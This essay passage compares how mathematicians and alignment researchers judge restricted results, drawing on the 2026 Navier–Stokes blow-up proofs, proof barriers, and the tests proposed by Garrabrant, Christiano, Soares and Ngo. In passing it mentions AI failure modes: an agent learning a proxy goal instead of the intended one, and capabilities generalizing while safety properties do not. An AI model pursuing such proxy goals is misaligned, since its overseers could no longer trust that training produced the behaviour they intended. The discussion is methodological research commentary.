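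We can find the step that uses the restriction without knowing whether that step can be replaced. Stepanov's derivatives could be replaced, but the energy bound could not, because some three-dimensional flows blow up. Whether a method seems to need the restriction also depends on how we describe it. Pólya's construction of a square in a triangle seems to need a right angle if we describe it as bisecting the angle, but not if we describe it as following the loose corner.

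### Would the same argument also prove something false?

Baker, Gill and Solovay used oracles to make this question precise for P versus NP. Scott Aaronson includes a quicker version in his list of signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022) discusses two of these signs. In Aaronson's version, anyone who claims a proof should be able to explain at once why it fails for XOR-SAT, a relative of 3-SAT that is in P. Each XOR-SAT clause states whether an odd or even number of its variables are true, so a program can eliminate the variables one at a time, as in ordinary linear equations. Because XOR-SAT is easy, a correct argument that 3-SAT is hard must fail at some step when applied to XOR-SAT.

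Tao's 2014 paper applied the same idea to fluids. Tao wanted to prove that energy was not enough in three dimensions. Experts already suspected this from the scaling calculation, but the calculation was only a heuristic, and people kept trying.

The difficult part of the Navier–Stokes equations is the term that describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. A typical attempt to prove that flows stay smooth uses two facts about this term: it neither creates nor destroys energy, and standard estimates limit how large it can be for a flow of a given size. Tao replaced the term with an average of many altered copies, made by rotating the flow, rescaling it by a limited amount and changing the weights of the waves that make it up. The averaged term obeys essentially the same estimates because each copy does, and Tao chose the average so that it also conserves energy.

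Tao then constructed a smooth flow that blows up under the averaged equation. In an earlier and simpler model, energy also passed from larger scales to smaller ones, but it spread over many scales at once and friction dissipated it. His equation works like an electrical circuit with a delay. Each scale holds its energy until nearly all of it has arrived, then quickly passes it to the next. The steps get shorter, as in the sequence of small copies, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

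Any proof that uses only the energy law and those estimates would also show that flows stay smooth under the averaged equation, which is false. This is a barrier in the same sense as relativization. It does not rule out proofs that use finer details of the true equations.

However, a barrier to an argument is not direct evidence about whether the argument's conclusion is true. A mathematician who responded to the paper by looking for a subtler proof of smoothness would have been looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Tao saw that smoothness might be false, and proposed adapting his construction to make solutions of the real equations blow up.

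### The blow-ups of 2026

The 2026 solutions came from two other lines of work, both of which started with restricted results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces one of them to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo studied the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found that it seemed to form a singularity. Mathematicians can turn such a simulation into a proof by bounding all its possible errors, and this became the dominant approach. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, points out that when there is a boundary, the singularity comes from the fluid's interaction with it, whereas in a fluid without a boundary it would have to come from the fluid's own motion.

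Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa removed the boundary and allowed an outside force instead. This can make the problem trivial, because we can choose a motion that blows up and define the force as whatever balances the equations. The difficulty is making the fluid blow up while the force stays smooth.

Their method builds the flow in layers, which Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes in general terms:

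1. Start with a smooth flow and the force that produces it.
2. Add a small, very fine ripple. The existing flow amplifies it exponentially, while the ripple has hardly any effect on the existing flow.
3. The new flow does not quite satisfy the equations with the old force, so add a small correction to the force.
4. Repeat with finer ripples that appear closer and closer to the time of the blow-up.

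The corrections have to shrink extremely fast for the total force to be smooth. Suppose a correction has a height of one millionth and a frequency of 1,000. Each derivative multiplies its size by about 1,000, so the first derivative is about 1/1,000, the second about 1 and the third about 1,000. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but the force in their proof was not fully smooth.

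On September 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced that a variant of this method gives blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two simpler models. The next day, OpenAI announced a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force drives it to a singularity. The official prize problem allows such a force, so the proof settled the problem, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model formalized it in Lean in 17 hours. According to Quanta, both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

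The older question about fluids with no outside force was still open. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a Lean-checked proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved this for the Euler equations.

The unforced Navier–Stokes proof probably did not build on the forced one. Tao describes a different strategy, in which a computer finds an approximate solution that keeps repeating itself at smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. In September, Tao (2026) called the search for such candidates the more mainstream approach. The abstract of Buckmaster's July talk, reposted by theHigherGeometer (2026), suggests that he was working on it before the forced results. The forced work may have helped with the Euler equations, since Buckmaster wrote in September that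 an unfinished result on fluids with weaker friction suggested a path to the unforced case.

Asking where the proof uses the restriction would have given a useful warning here. The layered method uses the force to absorb an error at every layer, and it has no way to absorb those errors without a force. The case with a rough force was a stepping stone to the case with a smooth force, but that does not seem to have led to the case with no force.

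### Reductions, ceilings and the hard part

A special case is always at least as easy as the general problem, so Christiano could start with low stakes without doing unnecessary work. A much stronger sign that a special case is a stepping stone is a reduction in the other direction, which turns a solution of the special case into a solution of the general problem. Clique has such a reduction among NP problems, and so does the monotone case for slice functions.

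Such a reduction guarantees that the special case is worth solving, but the special case may be as hard as the general problem. For example, nobody has yet proved a strong enough monotone bound for a slice function. Reductions can also be too inefficient to help, like the translation of the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT.

A method's ceiling is a limit that we can calculate before the method reaches it. Counting zeros had a ceiling from the start, since even a share of 100% would have allowed exceptions. Wu and Wang calculated one for Williams's route from algorithms to lower bounds, where the October algorithm cannot give a lower bound above about n√log n gates. Energy arguments for fluids also have a ceiling, because they need friction with an exponent of about 2.5, but real friction has an exponent of 2.

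Some apparent limits only reflect how far people have got. Tao (2026) explains that before September, the layered method could produce forces with some smoothness, but not fully smooth ones. A variant removed this restriction, which somebody might have taken for a limit of the method itself. Other limits rest on assumptions. Anyone who had stopped looking for a faster algorithm because of the exponential time hypothesis would have had to reconsider in October.

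The last question is whether the restriction removes the difficulty. In three dimensions, a flow can stretch a spinning column of fluid along its axis, which makes the column narrow and spin faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. Two-dimensional fluids lack this important effect because the axis always points out of the plane, so the flow can't stretch the column. In alignment, giving debaters unlimited computing power removed the problem of flaws that neither side can find. But giving FairBot unlimited computation left in place the circular reasoning that made cooperation puzzling, and the proof carried over to finite searches.

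We often can't tell which structure matters until the problem is solved. For example, the derivative seemed essential to Stepanov's method, but Alpöge's proof needed only something that plays a similar role.

### How alignment researchers judge partial work

Some of the tests that alignment researchers have proposed for partial results resemble these questions. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant suggested asking whether a proposal is robust to scale, meaning that it still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI system's capabilities change. A robust proposal does not depend on the system being too weak to find a loophole, or clever enough to work out what people really want. If one part of the system checks another, the proposal also does not depend on the two staying equally capable. The test is a way to find where a safety argument uses a restriction that is an unstated assumption about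 capability.

Christiano proposes a training method, then looks for a counterexample, which is a concrete, plausible story in which the method produces a dangerously misaligned system. One such story is enough to make him revise or abandon the method, even if he has no evidence that it would happen. For example, the agent that learned to move right instead of seeking the coin is a counterexample to any argument that relies only on training scores.

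This test is quick because nobody has to build the system. But a method passes only if it works in every plausible case, so the test can reject a method that would have worked on the systems people actually build. A story about how a method fails, like a mathematical counterexample, is more useful when it shows which assumption failed.

Nate Soares asked something closer to the last of the five questions when he reviewed a number of research plans in 2022. He argued that most of them miss the hard part of alignment. In his view, a system's abilities may at some point generalize far beyond its training, while the properties that kept it safe do not. A technique's success before that point would then be weak evidence about what happens after it.

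The objection depends on whether Soares has identified the hard part correctly, which nobody can yet prove. Some researchers prefer to work on concrete problems and see where they get stuck. Complexity theorists also rarely attack P versus NP directly, because barriers rule out the obvious approaches. Williams worked on faster search algorithms instead, but he had a theorem connecting them to lower bounds. Few alignment researchers have a similar theorem connecting their work to the problem they ultimately want to solve.

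Richard Ngo's test is whether a breakthrough has a compelling insight behind it. People need not be convinced that the idea solves the problem, but they should easily see that it would matter a great deal if true. His examples include Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Ngo applied the test to several directions in alignment and found none of them sufficient for the hard version of the problem. For example, he doubts that myopic agents can be both capable and safe. An agent that acts competently over long periods must do some thinking about the long term, and nobody knows how to keep that thinking from becoming goal-directed. He asked researchers to state which part of a proposal is supposed to solve the hard version of the problem, or to say that the proposal is meant only for worlds where alignment is fairly easy.

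Ngo named some exceptions himself. Turing machines might have looked like a complicated mess until Turing proved something with them, and physicists first saw quantization as a trick to make their equations work.

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi replied that the test is too strong. He expects that most great discoveries went through steps that looked clumsy or wrong at the time, and that researchers who applied the test early would have abandoned them. An insight may also seem compelling only after others have built a theory around it. Ngo liked this objection, and said he mainly wanted people to distinguish an idea that might solve alignment from the best idea they happen to have. Another commenter thought the test was useful for judging a claimed breakthrough but not for choosing what to work on.

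Eric Drexler, whose work Ngo had criticized, questioned the comparison with science. He argued that alignment aims to build something, and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. Spaceflight was hard, but no single insight solved it, so he thought it would be a mistake to ask which part solves the hard problem. Ngo had already acknowledged that alignment might be mostly engineering.

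The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Shimi's side. Specialists could not understand Alpöge's sketch, yet the proof was correct. Its main idea, a replacement for multiplicity over the integers, might still have passed Ngo's test with someone who knew Stepanov's method well, since whether an insight seems compelling depends partly on what the listener already knows.

Shimi has also argued that alignment researchers misunderstand one another because they rely on different ways of gaining knowledge. Scientists test their models against the world, and engineers try things and fix what breaks. Neither approach works directly on an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so researchers borrow other methods, including some from theoretical computer science.

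One of Shimi's examples is the orthogonality thesis, which states that a highly capable AI system could have almost any goal. He compares it to the barriers around P versus NP, because it rules out arguments that infer good goals from high capability alone. It would still rule out these arguments if some goals turned out to be possible only for simple systems. Since he wrote, AI agents have become capable enough for researchers to observe some of the predicted failures directly, but researchers still need an argument that what they learn from these agents will apply to later ones.

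### Where the comparison with mathematics weakens

Lean users could certify Alpöge's proof in a day because the Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement that experts already agreed on. Alignment has no agreed formal statement. Christiano's limit on total loss, the judge that Melo and colleagues assume, and Nayebi's five objectives describe different goals, and a system could meet one but fail another. A researcher might find a perfect reduction from one of these formal problems to a special case and still have solved the wrong problem.

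Even in mathematics, a proof checker can only confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. People have to decide whether the statement means what they intended, and in alignment, choosing the right statement is much of the problem. The written version of a proof may also differ from the formal one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result does not correspond to the written argument. The formal theorem still holds, but that does not show that every step of the written argument is correct.

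An AI system could still fail even if we had a correct theorem about its algorithm. A commenter on Ngo's post who works on safety-critical systems listed several possible causes, including compiler bugs, faulty hardware, flipped bits in memory, misuse, and staff who gradually come to accept unsafe practices. Mathematicians don't have to worry about any of these once they have a proof.

Unlike the objects mathematicians study, AI systems change every few months. A proof about constant-depth circuits stays true, but a training method that works on one model may fail on the next. Researchers therefore have to recheck a restricted result whenever the systems change. The restriction itself may also stop holding, as when a result assumes that each decision has low stakes and a more capable agent raises them.

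How long a method takes to generalize also matters. Stepanov's method was valuable even though 57 years passed before anyone used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If an alignment method took that long to generalize, the general version could arrive after the systems it was meant for.

This makes it more important whether a restricted solution is useful in itself. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would be valuable even if nobody went further, because it implies most of the consequences of the full hypothesis. Similarly, a company that can keep the stakes low for an AI research agent gains some safety from Christiano's argument, whether or not anyone extends it to single catastrophic acts. If time is short, such a result may be more useful than a stepping stone that leads to a general solution decades later. But the company might then rely on the argument for a system that no longer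 meets the restriction.

### Hindsight

Any collection of cases like this one overrepresents famous successes, because people write histories of the restricted results that led somewhere and mostly forget the rest. This makes promising signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 10 out of 100 restricted results are stepping stones, and that a certain sign appears in 8 of those 10 but also in 27 of the other 90. Someone who studies only the successes will find the sign in 80% of them. But only 8 of the 35 results with the sign are stepping stones, so when a researcher sees it in a new result, the chance that the result is a stepping stone is about 23%.

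We also tend to forget what experts believed at the time. Córdoba told Quanta that ten years earlier nobody thought the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported that some prominent mathematicians thought a solution was close, although experts had earlier told Howlett that the problem was centuries beyond their reach. OpenAI announced its proof less than three months later.

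The layered method and computer simulations each led to a solution within three months of each other, so a researcher could have been right to choose either. But the layered method would have been easy to dismiss in 2023, because it required a rough force and its inventors were outsiders in a field that mostly relied on simulations.

Without a barrier, calling a restricted result a dead end is only a prediction that no one will extend it. Such predictions are riskier now that AI systems can try old methods quickly. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days to take an approach that few mathematicians had pursued and extend it to the Navier–Stokes equations.
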